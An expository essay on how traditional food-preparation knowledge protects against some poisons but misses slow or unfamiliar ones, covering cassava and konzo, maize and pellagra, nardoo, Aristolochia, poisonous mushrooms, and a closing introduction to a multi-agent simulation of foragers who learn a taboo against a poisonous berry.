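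The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary in *Current Biology*, takes this as a sign that sophisticated technology can develop without complete causal understanding. Some features of the bow may have come from someone's good idea and others from generations of copying whatever shot well. ASU News reports that the researchers next wanted to find out which features go with causal knowledge, and whether people acquire them through teaching, watching or practice. One could ask the same questions about each step of cassava processing, instead of asking whether the whole process is transparent or opaque.

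### How the first users might have begun

Wooding and Peña write that "nobody knows how people first cracked the problem". Those people left no account, and grating and washing a root leaves few traces from which an archaeologist could work out why they did it. However, the chemistry shows that cassava was a much easier poison to learn about than the single fatal food in the valley of fifty.

A person could survive a taste of raw bitter cassava. Ten grams of root with 310 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram contain about 3 milligrams, which is less than a healthy adult can get rid of in an hour. The root tastes bitter, and a larger helping makes people ill within hours, usually well before they would eat it again. Someone who sampled it as cautiously as a rat would discover that it was dangerous and could then change it in some way and try again. They would learn the same day whether each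 change had worked, at least against the fast-acting part of the poison.

Johns and Kubo think that many detoxification methods began with accidents of this kind. Heating, soaking, fermenting and drying all happen in ordinary life, and all can make a plant taste noticeably better. A root might fall in a stream and lose its bitterness, or lie forgotten in a damp pit until it turned sour. They also mention David Harris's suggestion that people first put certain plants into streams to poison fish. Someone could later have picked up a soaked plant and discovered that it had become edible.

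Other methods may have begun when people found a second use for something they already had. People who pounded nuts to open them already had the tools to pound roots. Cooks who boiled water by dropping in hot, ash-covered stones might have noticed that the ash improved some foods. On the coast, salt water would have been the easiest water to use. Some animals eat clay, and Johns and Kubo see the human habit of adding clay to bitter food as an extension of this behavior. These suggestions are reasonable, but none has direct evidence.

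Animals might also have helped in a simpler way. Farmers can see that insects and other animals damage some cassava plants and leave others alone, and may conclude that the untouched plants are more poisonous. This would help them sort varieties, but not learn how to make the poisonous ones safe to eat.

Hunger could explain why people kept trying to make bitter cassava edible. Someone with plenty of other food has no need to try a bitter root again, just as a well-fed rat never goes back to a food that once made it ill. A hungry family with large, starchy roots all around it has good reason to try soaking them, grating them or cooking them for longer. It also has less time to find out whether a new method is safe, so hunger would also have led some people to adopt bad methods.

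Amazonian farmers also changed the plant itself. By replanting the roots they liked best, they created varieties that range from mild to very poisonous. The first growers may have eaten milder roots that needed only cooking, then moved on to more poisonous ones after learning to grate and wash them. Or they may have started with poisonous wild roots and bred the mild ones later. In the first case, the roots would have become more dangerous in small steps, and growers would already have had a working method for the previous variety at each step. In the second, someone would have had to work out most of the treatment before cassava was worth planting.

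## Cassava, maize and nardoo without their traditional preparation

European explorers carried cassava around the world between the 16th and 19th centuries, and it is now a staple across much of Africa. Konzo, a paralysing disease that researchers link to badly processed cassava, occurs over wide areas of southern, central and eastern Africa. It is unknown in South and Central America, according to Burns, Gleadow and colleagues (2010), in *Cassava: The Drought, War and Famine Crop in a Changing World*. Africans may have received cassava without learning how to prepare it. Preparation can also fail when people know the method but are too hungry or hurried to follow it, or when the plant has become so poisonous that the usual steps no longer remove enough of the poison. Teaching the method would not help in those cases.

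### Two illnesses from one root

Acute cyanide poisoning usually begins four to six hours after a meal, with dizziness, headache, vomiting and diarrhoea. It can kill, but survivors have no lasting difficulty moving. Konzo follows several weeks of eating little except high-cyanide cassava. Both legs become stiff and weak, usually in less than a week and sometimes during a long walk (Nzwalo and Cliff 2011, *Konzo*). The damage is permanent. Some people can still walk unaided, others need sticks, and the worst affected cannot walk at all. Most people with konzo are children over three or women of childbearing age.

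Konzo affects people who also eat too little protein for their bodies to dispose of the cyanide. Nobody knows exactly which substance damages the nerves. Nzwalo and Cliff caution that the evidence implicating cyanide comes mainly from comparing communities, and that cyanide from other sources is not known to cause the same damage. Published papers had reported 6,788 cases by 2009, but most patients live far from any hospital, and unofficial reports had already put the total in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 100,000 in 2000.

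### Mozambique, 1981

In 1981, during a severe drought, people in the remote north of Mozambique began losing the use of their legs. Doctors first suspected a virus. Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor working there, feared chemical weapons and sent his family away, according to the BBC. *Konzo and continuing cyanide intoxication from cassava in Mozambique* (Cliff, Muquingue and colleagues, 2010) reports that health workers searching by motorcycle and on foot eventually counted more than 1,100 patients. *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region* reports that 34 in every 1,000 people had the disease in one village, Acordos de Lusaka.

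Rosling's colleague Julie Cliff, an epidemiologist, traced the paralysis to cassava. The drought had left families with almost nothing else to eat, and they were too hungry to wait until the roots were safe. The drought had also made the roots more dangerous. Flour made during it contained three times as much cyanide as usual, according to Global Health NOW's *Bitter Harvest* (2016). So skipped steps were only part of the cause, and no one can say how many people would have escaped paralysis if every family had fully processed its roots.

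War can have similar effects without a drought. Another konzo epidemic in northern Mozambique affected more than 600 people in 1992 and 1993. ENN's *Konzo Associated with War in Mozambique* reports that it followed months of heavy fighting and that 30 in every 1,000 people in the worst-hit area developed the disease.

### One night of soaking instead of four

The clearest evidence of people shortening a process they knew comes from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling, describes a 1989 comparison of villages in Bandundu, where konzo was common, with villages in Bas-Zaire, where nobody had reported it. Women in both regions made bitter cassava roots safe by soaking them in ponds or rivers until they fermented and softened.

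Women in Bandundu used to soak cassava roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway reached the area, and traders began to arrive from the capital in lorries. They wanted roots soaked for only two or three nights, because roots soaked for longer were softer and broke up on the journey. The women then cut the time further, sometimes to a single night. Of the 50 women interviewed, 58% said they shortened the soaking to sell more cassava and 28% said it saved time.

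When interviewed alone, nearly all the women said they soaked their own family's roots for three nights. In group discussions, however, women said most families ate short-soaked roots during dry seasons. They knew these roots could make people dizzy and sick within hours. Health workers had by then told them about konzo too, which may be why few admitted to the shortcut in private. The women knew the recipe and had some idea of the danger, but they took the risk because they needed the money.

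In Bas-Zaire, women treated four nights of soaking as the minimum. Their main dish, a steamed dough called chikwangue, needs soft, well-soaked roots, so hurrying the soaking would spoil the meal. Tukanoan women have a similar reason to let their mash rest. Bandundu families mostly ate fufu, a stiff porridge which cooks can make even from badly soaked roots. But Bas-Zaire was also less poor than Bandundu and sold its cassava for better prices, so the dish may explain only part of the difference.

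Banea and colleagues then asked two Bandundu women to process roots from one harvest using three shortcuts. The table shows the flour's cyanide content in milligrams per kilogram of dry weight. The safe limit is 10.

| Shortcut | Still in linamarin and similar compounds | In acetone cyanohydrin and similar compounds | Total, including free cyanide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole roots, soaked one night and dried for four days | 11 | 95 | 115 |
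| Pounded roots, soaked one night and dried for a day | 1 | 19 | 26 |
| Pounded roots, soaked two nights and dried for a day | 179 | 3 | 185 |

When the roots were pounded, the extra night of soaking made the flour about seven times as poisonous. The roots soaked longer were softer and broke into thin pieces that dried quickly, and the enzyme stopped working once they were dry, leaving most of the linamarin intact. The firmer roots stayed damp for longer, so the enzyme kept breaking the linamarin down. Someone who knew only that soaking removes poison would have guessed wrong about which flour was safer. The researchers' advice for places like Bandundu was "Stick to grandmother's methods." All the samples came from a single harvest, and another batch might behave differently.

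Shortcuts in processing do not explain every outbreak. Bonmarin, Nunga and Perea (2002), in *Konzo outbreak south west Democratic Republic Congo 1996*, found 237 people with konzo around the town of Kahemba, 101 of whom had fallen ill in 1996. Cassava processing had not changed and did not differ between villages, and the study could not fully account for the rise. Villagers may have hidden their shortcuts, as they did in Bandundu, or their diet may have worsened. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, a study from the east of the country, gives nutrition a prominent role.

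Knowing the cause of konzo is not always enough to prevent it. Marie Kavumbu, who lives in Kahemba and has sons with the disease, told a reporter for Pulitzer Center's *Poverty Plus a Poisonous Plant Blamed for Paralysis in Rural Africa* (2017) that she knew cassava was responsible. Neighbours gave the family roots every few days. But she could not stand, and her son could not get his wheelchair down the path to the river. The family had not eaten for two days and could not wait for the roots to soak.

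### Flour from an unknown source

In September 2017, 33 people went to hospital with vomiting, diarrhoea and stomach pains after a funeral in western Uganda. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour* (Alitubeera, Eyu and colleagues, 2019) reports 98 probable cases in total, including two deaths. Half of the patients were ten or younger. New cases peaked a few hours after the funeral meal, then again after the evening meals on each of the next three days. Only 6% of patients had a fever, which made an infection unlikely.

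The investigators interviewed 88 patients and 176 neighbours of similar age who had eaten cassava that week without getting sick. All 88 patients had bought flour from shops supplied by one wholesaler, but so had 80% of the healthy neighbours, which is not surprising if the wholesaler also sold safe batches. Five samples of the suspect batch averaged 88 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, almost nine times the safe limit. At the lowest reported lethal dose, a child weighing 30 kilograms could die from eating about 170 grams of this flour.

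The batch came from Tanzania and was cheaper than other flour on sale. Investigators suspected that it was made from a very bitter variety, partly because funeral guests remembered the dish as pure white, whereas flour from the sweet varieties that local farmers mostly grew is cream-coloured. A cook who bought the flour could not tell which plant it came from or how long it had been soaked, so she would not have recognised the danger even if she knew traditional processing perfectly. The police confiscated the remaining flour from the shops.

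### Children who seem healthy

Cassava may also harm children who never develop konzo. In affected parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, children without the disease scored lower on cognitive tests than children from unaffected areas. Chen and Wu (2024), in *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, estimated how much intelligence children lose across the country. They took their central figure from an earlier study, which found that test scores were 0.19 points lower for each extra milligram of cyanide per kilogram of household flour. The median flour in their model contained about 12.5 milligrams per kilogram, which gives an estimated loss of 2.37 points. For the 5% of flour with the most cyanide, the estimated loss was at least 8 points.

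A small average loss pushes many more children below a score of 70, the threshold for intellectual disability. Chen and Wu estimate 1,643 additional cases per 100,000 children, nearly all of them mild. This estimate rests on an association found in one study, and families with poisonous flour probably have other disadvantages that statistical adjustment can't fully remove. The uncertainty range also extends down to zero. But if the loss is real, parents could hardly discover it themselves, because nobody can see that a child would have scored two points higher on different flour.

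### When the plant changes

Cassava became popular in Africa partly because it survives drought, but drought makes it more poisonous. Burns and colleagues cite measurements from northern Mozambique, where cassava flour contained about 40 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in years of average rainfall and 120 in a drought year. Heat may make this worse. In an experiment described in Monash University's *Cassava: Achieving food security and safety in the face of climate change*, the potential cyanide in the roots was 600% higher after drought at 34°C than after drought at 23°C.

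A family can therefore follow its usual method exactly and still be poisoned. New varieties create the same problem. ECHOcommunity, an agricultural information network, quotes an account of sun-drying in East Africa, a method that removes cyanide poorly. Sun-drying probably caused little trouble while people grew sweet cassava, then became inadequate when they switched to more productive and more poisonous plants. Farmers kept using it, perhaps without any sign at first that it was no longer adequate.

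People can correctly recognise a danger and choose a better method that still isn't good enough. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) reports that during droughts many Mozambican families get sick and switch from sun-drying the roots to fermenting them in heaps. This removes about half of the cyanide, but a drop from 120 milligrams to 60 still leaves more than the flour contains in an ordinary year.

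Chemists found a further step that takes hours rather than days. A cook mixes the finished flour with water, spreads it in a thin layer and leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The water restarts the reaction that drying had stopped, and the cyanide escapes into the air. This wetting method removes more than 80% of the remaining cyanide. Flour with 120 milligrams would still contain up to 24, but a family that had also fermented its roots in heaps could get close to the safe limit.

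In 2010, researchers taught the method to women in Kay Kalenge, a Congolese village that already had 34 konzo cases. No new cases occurred in the next 18 months, and women were still using the method five years later. It also spread by word of mouth to three neighbouring villages. The method also removes the porridge's bitter taste, so cooks get an immediate benefit as well as a delayed one.

The method was less popular in three Mozambican villages where Nhassico and colleagues introduced it in 2012. Only 30–40% of households used it in two of them, and fewer in the third, Cava, compared with 68–94% in Congolese villages. The researchers think women had little reason to use it because there had been few new cases since the last drought. This makes it hard to keep the method in use in places where a drought could suddenly make it necessary. The share of Cava's schoolchildren whose urine showed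 dangerously high cyanide exposure fell from 52% to 17%. But Cava used the method least, and there were no comparison villages, so some of the fall probably had another cause.

A more drastic solution is to change the plant. In *CRISPR-Cas9-mediated knockout of CYP79D1 and CYP79D2 in cassava attenuates toxic cyanogen production*, Gomez, Berkoff and colleagues (2023) disabled two genes and grew cassava with no measurable cyanide in a greenhouse. This doesn't show how the plants would fare in fields with pests and thieves. Jean-Paul Mugisho, a Congolese man with konzo, told the Pulitzer Center reporter that militias dig up sweet cassava but leave the bitter roots in the ground, so families who fled can find food when they return. Cyanide-free cassava might save those families from having to soak the roots, but militias might take the crop.

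### Maize without lime

Maize also left the Americas without its usual preparation, but it caused disease for a different reason. Cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally boil the dried kernels with lime, an alkaline powder made from burnt limestone or shells, and soak them overnight. Other Native American peoples used wood ash. The alkali loosens the hulls and helps the ground maize form a dough, so cooks have good reason to use it even if they know nothing about nutrition.

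The treatment also frees niacin, a B vitamin that in maize is mostly bound to larger molecules people cannot digest. The body can make some niacin from tryptophan, a component of protein, but maize contains little of that either. People who live mainly on untreated maize may therefore develop pellagra, a deficiency disease that causes a rough red rash, diarrhoea, confusion and, if it continues, death. Lime removes no toxin from the maize, and people who eat untreated maize with enough meat, milk or other sources of niacin stay healthy.

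European farmers adopted maize because it yielded well, and they ground it dry, as they did wheat. Their mills already dealt with the hulls, so they probably saw no use for the lime. Gaspar Casal, a Spanish doctor, described pellagra among the peasants of Asturias in 1735. It later became common in northern Italy, where poor labourers lived on maize porridge. Officials there counted about 100,000 sufferers in 1881.

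In 1906, 88 patients at an Alabama asylum fell ill with pellagra and 57 died. Over the next 35 years, the disease affected roughly three million Americans and killed about 100,000, mostly in the South. Poor Southerners ate a lot of cornmeal, molasses and fatty pork, which together supplied little usable niacin. Some families still made hominy the traditional way, by treating maize with lye, but everyday cornmeal was untreated, and new milling machines also removed the most nutritious part of the kernel.

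Many doctors blamed pellagra on an infection or a poison in mouldy maize. Joseph Goldberger, who took charge of the US Public Health Service's investigation in 1914, noticed that asylum patients developed it while the staff did not. He arranged for two Mississippi orphanages to serve more milk, eggs, meat and beans, and the disease almost disappeared from both. In 1915, he tested whether diet could cause pellagra in volunteers at a prison farm, who were promised pardons. Eleven men ate mainly maize, white flour, rice, sweet potatoes and syrup for about six months. Six developed pellagra, while none of the prisoners on the normal diet did.

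To rule out infection, Goldberger, his wife and several colleagues exposed themselves to patients' blood, scabs and excrement, and none of them became ill. He later found that brewer's yeast was a cheap way to prevent the disease. The missing vitamin was identified in 1937, when the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem cured a similar disease in dogs with nicotinic acid, a form of niacin.

Pellagra is strong evidence that a practice can be useful for reasons its users don't know. A European who asked a Mexican cook what the lime was for might have been told, correctly, that it softened the maize, and sensibly concluded that a good mill made it unnecessary. The harm took months to appear and mostly spared people who could afford a varied diet, so it was hard to trace to the missing lime. Once Goldberger knew that something was lacking in the diet, he could replace it with milk, meat or yeast, whichever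 was available, without bringing back the lime. But a tenant farmer who could not afford milk gained little from knowing that it would help.

### Nardoo at Cooper's Creek

In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper's Creek, in the dry interior of Australia, while returning from a crossing of the continent. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that looks like clover. The BBC reports that Burke then quarrelled with the Yandruwandha and drove them away by firing his pistol. The three men gathered nardoo and made their own cakes. These filled their stomachs, but the men grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died. King went to the Yandruwandha for help and lived with them until a rescue party arrived months later.

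Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The body needs this vitamin to get energy from food properly, so someone who lacks it may waste away while eating large meals. Sheep that graze on nardoo can die of this deficiency. According to the BBC, the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step reduced the danger. On this explanation, the explorers ate nardoo without copying enough of the preparation.

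Whether it killed Burke and Wills is less certain. Wills's diary shows that they lived largely on nardoo for more than a month, long enough for a vitamin deficiency to be a plausible cause, though the BBC says they died within a week of making their own cakes, which would be very quick. But they had already spent months on short rations, and the nights were cold. Wills also noted that nardoo passed through him almost unchanged, which suggests that he was digesting little of it. The men cooked at least some of their nardoo, and heat destroys thiaminase, though nobody can tell how much was left. Hunger, cold and other deficiencies could have killed them even if the enzyme contributed little.

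King had eaten the same badly prepared nardoo as the other two, but the Yandruwandha gave him fish as well as their own cakes, so he may have recovered because he had more to eat. With only three men and no medical examination, the case is much weaker evidence for the importance of an exact recipe than maize or cassava. It does show that an outsider may learn little from being given a finished cake. The explorers knew that nardoo was edible because they had seen healthy people eat it, but after Burke fired his pistol, nobody was there to show them what they were doing wrong.

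## Slow poisons and look-alike mushrooms that tradition missed

Many people who got konzo or pellagra were missing a step that would have protected them. Others have been harmed while correctly following their own tradition, because it approved of something poisonous. Herbalists used the plant Aristolochia for more than two thousand years before anyone understood that it destroys kidneys and causes cancer. Europeans ate the brown roll-rim mushroom without knowing that it could suddenly kill someone who had eaten it for years. Knowledge that is correct in one country can also be fatal in another. Immigrants in California picked death caps that looked like edible mushrooms from home.

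### A herb that causes cancer years later

Aristolochia plants contain aristolochic acid, which permanently damages the small tubes in the kidneys. It also causes cancer, mostly in the upper urinary tract, which carries urine from the kidneys to the bladder. Doctors recognised the danger to people only in the 1990s, because of an accident, according to *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis*.

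A clinic in Brussels gave women slimming pills that mistakenly contained *Aristolochia fangchi* instead of the Chinese herb *Stephania tetrandra*. *Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury* reports about 100 cases of kidney disease in Belgium, and half of these patients needed treatment to replace their kidney function, usually a transplant. Nearly half of the patients with kidney failure later developed cancer, according to *Balkan endemic nephropathy*.

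These women were not following Chinese tradition, which called for a different plant. But the mistake gave high doses to many young women at a single clinic. Kidney failure is unusual at that age, so doctors had reason to ask what the patients had in common. A herbalist's patients would have been much harder to learn from. They took various remedies at various doses, and many were already ill, so any decline could look like the illness the herb was meant to treat. Someone who developed cancer years later had little reason to suspect the herb.

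Under the microscope, the Belgian patients' kidneys looked very similar to those of people with Balkan endemic nephropathy, a disease of unknown cause that had long affected certain villages near the Danube. Aristolochic acid turned out to cause both. It leaves fragments attached to DNA, called adducts, which can remain for decades. Researchers found these adducts in the Belgian women's kidneys, proving that they had taken the poison. A laboratory can therefore detect traces of a remedy that the patient has forgotten or never knew about.

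The adducts also cause a characteristic mutation. DNA is built from pairs of chemical units, and aristolochic acid often turns an A–T pair into a T–A pair. *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* reports that this change is rare in urinary tract cancers generally but frequent in tumours from both the Belgian and the Balkan patients. The mutations link the exposure shown by the adducts to the tumour itself.

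The Balkan villagers had eaten the poison in their bread because seeds of *Aristolochia clematitis*, which grew wild among their crops, got into the flour. In Taiwan, people took it as medicine. *Latency period of aristolochic acid-induced upper urinary tract urothelial carcinoma* reports that at least 39% of Taiwanese people took herbal products containing aristolochic acid between 1997 and 2003. Those who took more had higher risks of kidney failure and cancer. Researchers needed a national health insurance database to see this pattern, and herbalists had no comparable records.

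The discovery came too late for people who had already taken a harmful amount. *Systematic Overview of Aristolochic Acids* (Han, Xian and colleagues, 2019) describes the damage as irreversible and reports no established effective treatment.

### A mushroom that becomes dangerous after many meals

The brown roll-rim, *Paxillus involutus*, grows across the Northern Hemisphere, and people used to eat it widely. Raw or undercooked, it often upsets the stomach of everyone who shares the meal, so cooks have good reason to heat it thoroughly. It also has another effect that is much rarer and harder to notice.

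*Fatal Immunohaemolysis after the Consumption of the Poison Pax Mushroom* (Stöver, Haberl and colleagues, 2019) describes two people who died after eating roll-rims. The first, a 46-year-old man from Kazakhstan, had often gathered and eaten them with his wife over ten years, and neither had reported any ill effects. About three hours after another meal of them, he had severe pain in his lower back. His liver failed, his blood began to clot throughout his body, and he died four days after the meal. His wife had no symptoms. The second, a 32-year-old woman, fell ill two hours after eating roll-rims and other mushrooms with her parents. She died three days later, and her parents remained well.

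The proposed explanation is an immune reaction in which a few people produce antibodies against a substance in the mushroom. When they eat the mushroom again, the antibodies attach to the substance, and the resulting clumps stick to red blood cells and make them burst. This would explain why every known victim had eaten the mushroom before, and why only one person at a meal falls ill. But nobody has identified the substance. Both patients also had a condition that could destroy red blood cells on its own. The man had antibodies against his own red cells, and the woman had chronic hepatitis C. Stöver and colleagues suspect that such conditions make some regular eaters more vulnerable.

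If they are right, the usual evidence of safety is misleading. Rats are slow to blame a familiar food, and people reason the same way when they trust something they have eaten for ten years. With the roll-rim, those harmless meals may prepare the body for the fatal one. The wife's good health is also misleading, because a neighbour who knew she had eaten the same dish would probably conclude that something else had killed her husband.

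The harm is also very rare. Stöver and colleagues found only 14 earlier cases in English and German publications, six of them fatal. Doctors must have missed others, because the illness resembles death cap poisoning, but most villages that ate roll-rims may never have had a recognisable case.

### Boiling false morels

People who eat false morels know that the mushrooms are poisonous. These brown, brain-shaped mushrooms of the genus *Gyromitra* appear in spring, when few other edible mushrooms grow, and Finns consider them a delicacy. They contain gyromitrin, which breaks down in the body into monomethylhydrazine, a rocket fuel. Stomach pain and vomiting typically begin five to twelve hours after the meal. Severe poisoning can damage the liver, cause convulsions and kill.

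Foragers traditionally boiled or dried false morels. According to *False morel*, by the Finnish household organisation Martat, the instruction to boil them arose from a series of deaths in Sweden in the late 19th century. Finnish advice now is to boil them twice, each time for at least five minutes in three parts fresh water to one part mushrooms, and to throw the water away. The cook also has to air the kitchen, because the steam is poisonous.

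How well boiling seems to detoxify false morels depends on which poison is measured. Pasonen, Suomi and Hirvonen (2025), in *Gyromitriinin terveysriskien arviointi ja vähentämiskeinot korvasienissä*, a risk assessment for the Finnish Food Authority, compared two sets of experiments. Boiling twice left about 1% of the gyromitrin in the older set, but an average of 18% of the monomethylhydrazine in the later one, where five boilings still left 12.5%. Heat turns gyromitrin into monomethylhydrazine, so a test for gyromitrin alone could make the mushrooms seem much safer than they are. Pasonen and colleagues think this probably explains the difference, but say it needs more research. Drying leaves up to half of the poison.

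Boiling still protects well against sudden poisoning. Finns may eat up to three million meals of false morels in a good season, according to the Finnish Food Authority's *Nearly one-fifth of toxin remains in false morels despite boiling recommendation* (2025), and no Finn has died from eating them in recent decades. Between 2018 and 2023, the national poison centre received about 19 calls a year about people with symptoms after eating them, though many mild cases probably go unreported. These figures don't show whether the poison left after boiling does harm over many years.

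### Motor neurone disease in Montchavin

A slow harm may have affected people in Montchavin, a ski village in the French Alps. In 2009, the neurologist Emmeline Lagrange diagnosed a woman there with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses and kills. The village doctor told her it was the fourth case. Lagrange eventually found 16, according to Gavi's *A devastating nerve disease stalks a mountain village*. ALS is rare enough that a single doctor could notice the excess. It affects between 1 and 2.6 people per 100,000 each year, so a settlement of 200 people would normally have one case every two to five centuries.

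Lagrange and her colleagues tested for lead, radon and pollutants in water and soil without finding a common cause. In 2017, the neuroscientist Peter Spencer noticed wild mushrooms in their findings and asked which kind. Spencer had spent decades studying an epidemic of ALS on Guam, which he attributes to poisonous cycad seeds that people soaked before eating. Lagrange questioned patients and their families again. All 14 patients who took part had eaten false morels, while the 48 people in a comparison group had eaten other wild mushrooms but no false morels. *Early-onset, conjugal, twin-discordant, and clusters of sporadic ALS* (Spencer, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) adds that half of the patients had been acutely ill after eating false morels, 5 to 20 years before their muscles began to weaken.

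Chance could explain why Montchavin had so many cases. Santé publique France's *Investigation Report on Suspected Cases of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* examined ten cases in this Savoie village of about 900 people. Deaths from ALS there were about ten times the expected number, but after allowing for how much death rates in small places vary by chance, the agency concluded that random variation could account for the pattern. France has tens of thousands of municipalities, so a few will have alarming clusters of almost any rare disease by chance. The ALS specialist Jeffrey Rothstein also suspects coincidence and wants stronger evidence than an association.

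But chance is unlikely to explain why every patient had eaten false morels and nobody in the comparison group had. Differences in how people lived or answered the questions are more plausible explanations. The patients knew each other and told each other where to find the mushrooms, so they may have shared other habits too. Pasonen and colleagues mention smoking as another possible factor. The patients' answers also changed, since the 2017 findings reported only six who ate local mushrooms. Patients may have hidden the habit at first because selling false morels is illegal in France, though people in the comparison group had the same reason to hide it. The new questions may instead have influenced what patients and their families remembered.

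In *Corrected speciation and gyromitrin content of false morels linked to ALS patients*, Lagrange, Loriot and colleagues (2024) found that the mushrooms belonged to more poisonous species than the team had first reported, and that most patients had genes for clearing the toxin slowly or at an intermediate speed. The second finding adds little to the evidence, because most Europeans have such genes.

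*Hypothesis*, an article by Spencer, reports that evacuees from Karelia, where false morels were a traditional food, had an ALS rate of 18 per 100,000 in Finland, compared with 8 among other Finns. This fits the theory that false morels can cause ALS, but war and evacuation changed much more than the evacuees' diet, so the link is plausible but unproven. If it is real, the risk may be greatest for people who prepare the mushrooms badly, as the earlier illnesses in Montchavin suggest some patients did.

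### Death caps that look like mushrooms from home

Between November 2025 and May 2026, 50 people in California went to hospital after eating death caps or western destroying angels. Four needed liver transplants, and four died despite treatment. All the deaths came in the first four months. These are the state health department's figures, published in YubaNet's *El Niño Rains Could Trigger Another Poisonous Wild Mushroom Surge* (2026). California usually has fewer than five such poisonings a year.

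*Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings*, by Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, describes the first 39 patients, who were aged 18 months to 67 years and included 25 men and boys. They spoke at least six languages besides English: Spanish, Mixteco, Mam, Ukrainian, Russian and Mandarin. Many said that the mushrooms resembled edible ones in other countries. A 49-year-old man died after eating mushrooms similar to those he had eaten in Mexico. Another patient ate wild mushrooms for lack of food, and a homeless woman ate some from a bag left on a rubbish bin.

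A forager who has safely picked one kind of mushroom for thirty years can tell it from the others in the same woods, but may not be able to tell it from a death cap if none grow there. After moving to California, the forager can apply the old knowledge perfectly and still pick a death cap. Toddlers who choose a plant because it looks like one an adult ate from could make the same mistake. Local experience may not help much either, since death caps came to the United States from Europe, probably in contaminated soil.

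Heavy rain in late 2025 produced unusually large numbers of death caps, which made misidentification more likely. Immigrants had gathered mushrooms in California in earlier years too, so misidentification alone doesn't explain why there were so many cases that winter. We can't tell from the figures whether immigrants are worse at identifying mushrooms, because nobody knows how many people from each group went foraging. Death caps are native to Europe, so some of the Ukrainian and Russian speakers may have known about them and still confused them with another mushroom.

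Death caps and destroying angels can taste as good as edible species, so disliking bitterness doesn't protect people from them. Symptoms often begin more than six hours after the meal, so a forager who ate a small piece and waited an hour would notice nothing and might then eat a lethal amount. A survivor may well develop a taste aversion, as a rat would, but too late to limit the dose. Cooking does not destroy the poison, which stops liver cells from making proteins. Families often share the meal, so nobody tests the mushroom before the others eat it. In one group of 39 patients, six came from the same family.

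The first symptoms, vomiting and diarrhoea, are also easy to mistake for a stomach infection, and blood tests may not yet show liver damage. A 29-year-old man who had eaten 20 mushrooms went to an emergency department, where doctors diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home. He returned the next day and died four days later. The California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* warns that early symptoms can disappear within a day while fatal liver damage develops over the next two or three.

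The department advises people not to eat any wild mushrooms. It has translated its warnings into several languages and made a video in Mixteco, a mainly spoken language. Without these, immigrants who learned about mushrooms from relatives abroad would have little chance of hearing what Californians had learned from earlier poisonings.

### When a group can notice a poison

A group is more likely to notice a poison if it harms people quickly and often, and if the illness is distinctive. Communities can learn about death caps fairly easily because several people who shared a dish fall ill within a day, and some die within a week or two. Aristolochia is harder to identify as a poison because it may kill someone decades after the first dose, through an illness that can also have other causes.

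Suppose a village of 200 people eats a food that kills one eater in a thousand after twenty years. If people live to 50 on average, about four children are born each year, so about 400 people start eating the food each century. The village can expect 0.4 deaths from it per century, or one every 250 years. The table compares this with deadlier foods, ignoring people who die of something else first.

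| Share of eaters killed | Expected deaths per century | Chance of no deaths in a century |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 40 | Practically none |
| One in 100 | 4 | 2% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.4 | 67% |

So there is a two-in-three chance that the village sees no such death in a hundred years. If someone does die, the delay hides the cause, because the victim has eaten thousands of meals of many foods since childhood, and so have all the healthy neighbours. If the victim had died the same evening, people might have suspected the right dish after a single death, or blamed the wrong one.

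The poison is even harder to detect if the illness it causes has other common causes. Suppose the food causes a kind of kidney failure that kills one villager in a hundred anyway. A village that ate it would then expect 4.4 such deaths in a century instead of 4. Even perfect records from many villages might not reveal the difference. A hundred villages that ate the food would expect 440 deaths in a century, and a hundred that did not would expect 400, but about one time in twelve, the villages that ate the poison would have fewer deaths by chance. If the illness otherwise killed only one person in 100,000, the difference would be obvious, with about 40 deaths in the villages that ate the food and fewer than one in the others.

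That comparison also requires people who do not eat the food. If everyone eats it, the extra deaths seem normal. Doctors could compare the Belgian women with other women of their age, but a villager whose neighbours all ate the same contaminated bread had nobody similar to compare them with.

These cases are arguably unusual. Most traditional food knowledge concerns poisons that act within hours or days, and it generally works. Amazonian cooks remove most of the cyanide from cassava, Fijian women avoid the most dangerous fish during pregnancy, and Finns eat millions of false morels without dying of acute poisoning. Hospital figures also include foragers' mistakes but not their harmless meals. A food that kills one eater in a thousand after twenty years may still be worth eating if the alternative is hunger.

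The objection is right about fast poisons, but nobody can say how many slow ones traditions have missed, because the missed ones are the hardest to find. A century of safe eating in one village is good evidence that a food does not quickly kill one eater in a hundred, since such a food would have only a 2% chance of killing nobody. The same century is very weak evidence against a risk of one in a thousand, and even weaker if the deaths come twenty years later. A thousand more years would help only if somebody could connect the deaths with the food.

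## Simulated foragers with a rule against a poisonous berry

The designers of a simulation know which food is poisonous, and they can give a taboo to one group and withhold it from another. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this with artificial foragers in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) and published a fuller analysis in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). The foragers learned to avoid a slow poison only when others punished them for eating it, and they learned this better when the group also punished them for eating something harmless.

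### The berry game

Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them at a time played in a small flat world where berries of 24 colours grew. A round lasted 1,000 steps. An agent earned 4 points for each berry it ate, and the berries grew back so quickly that agents competed little for them. Pink berries were poisonous. Eating one had no effect for 100 steps, but after that every berry the agent ate was worth only 1 point.

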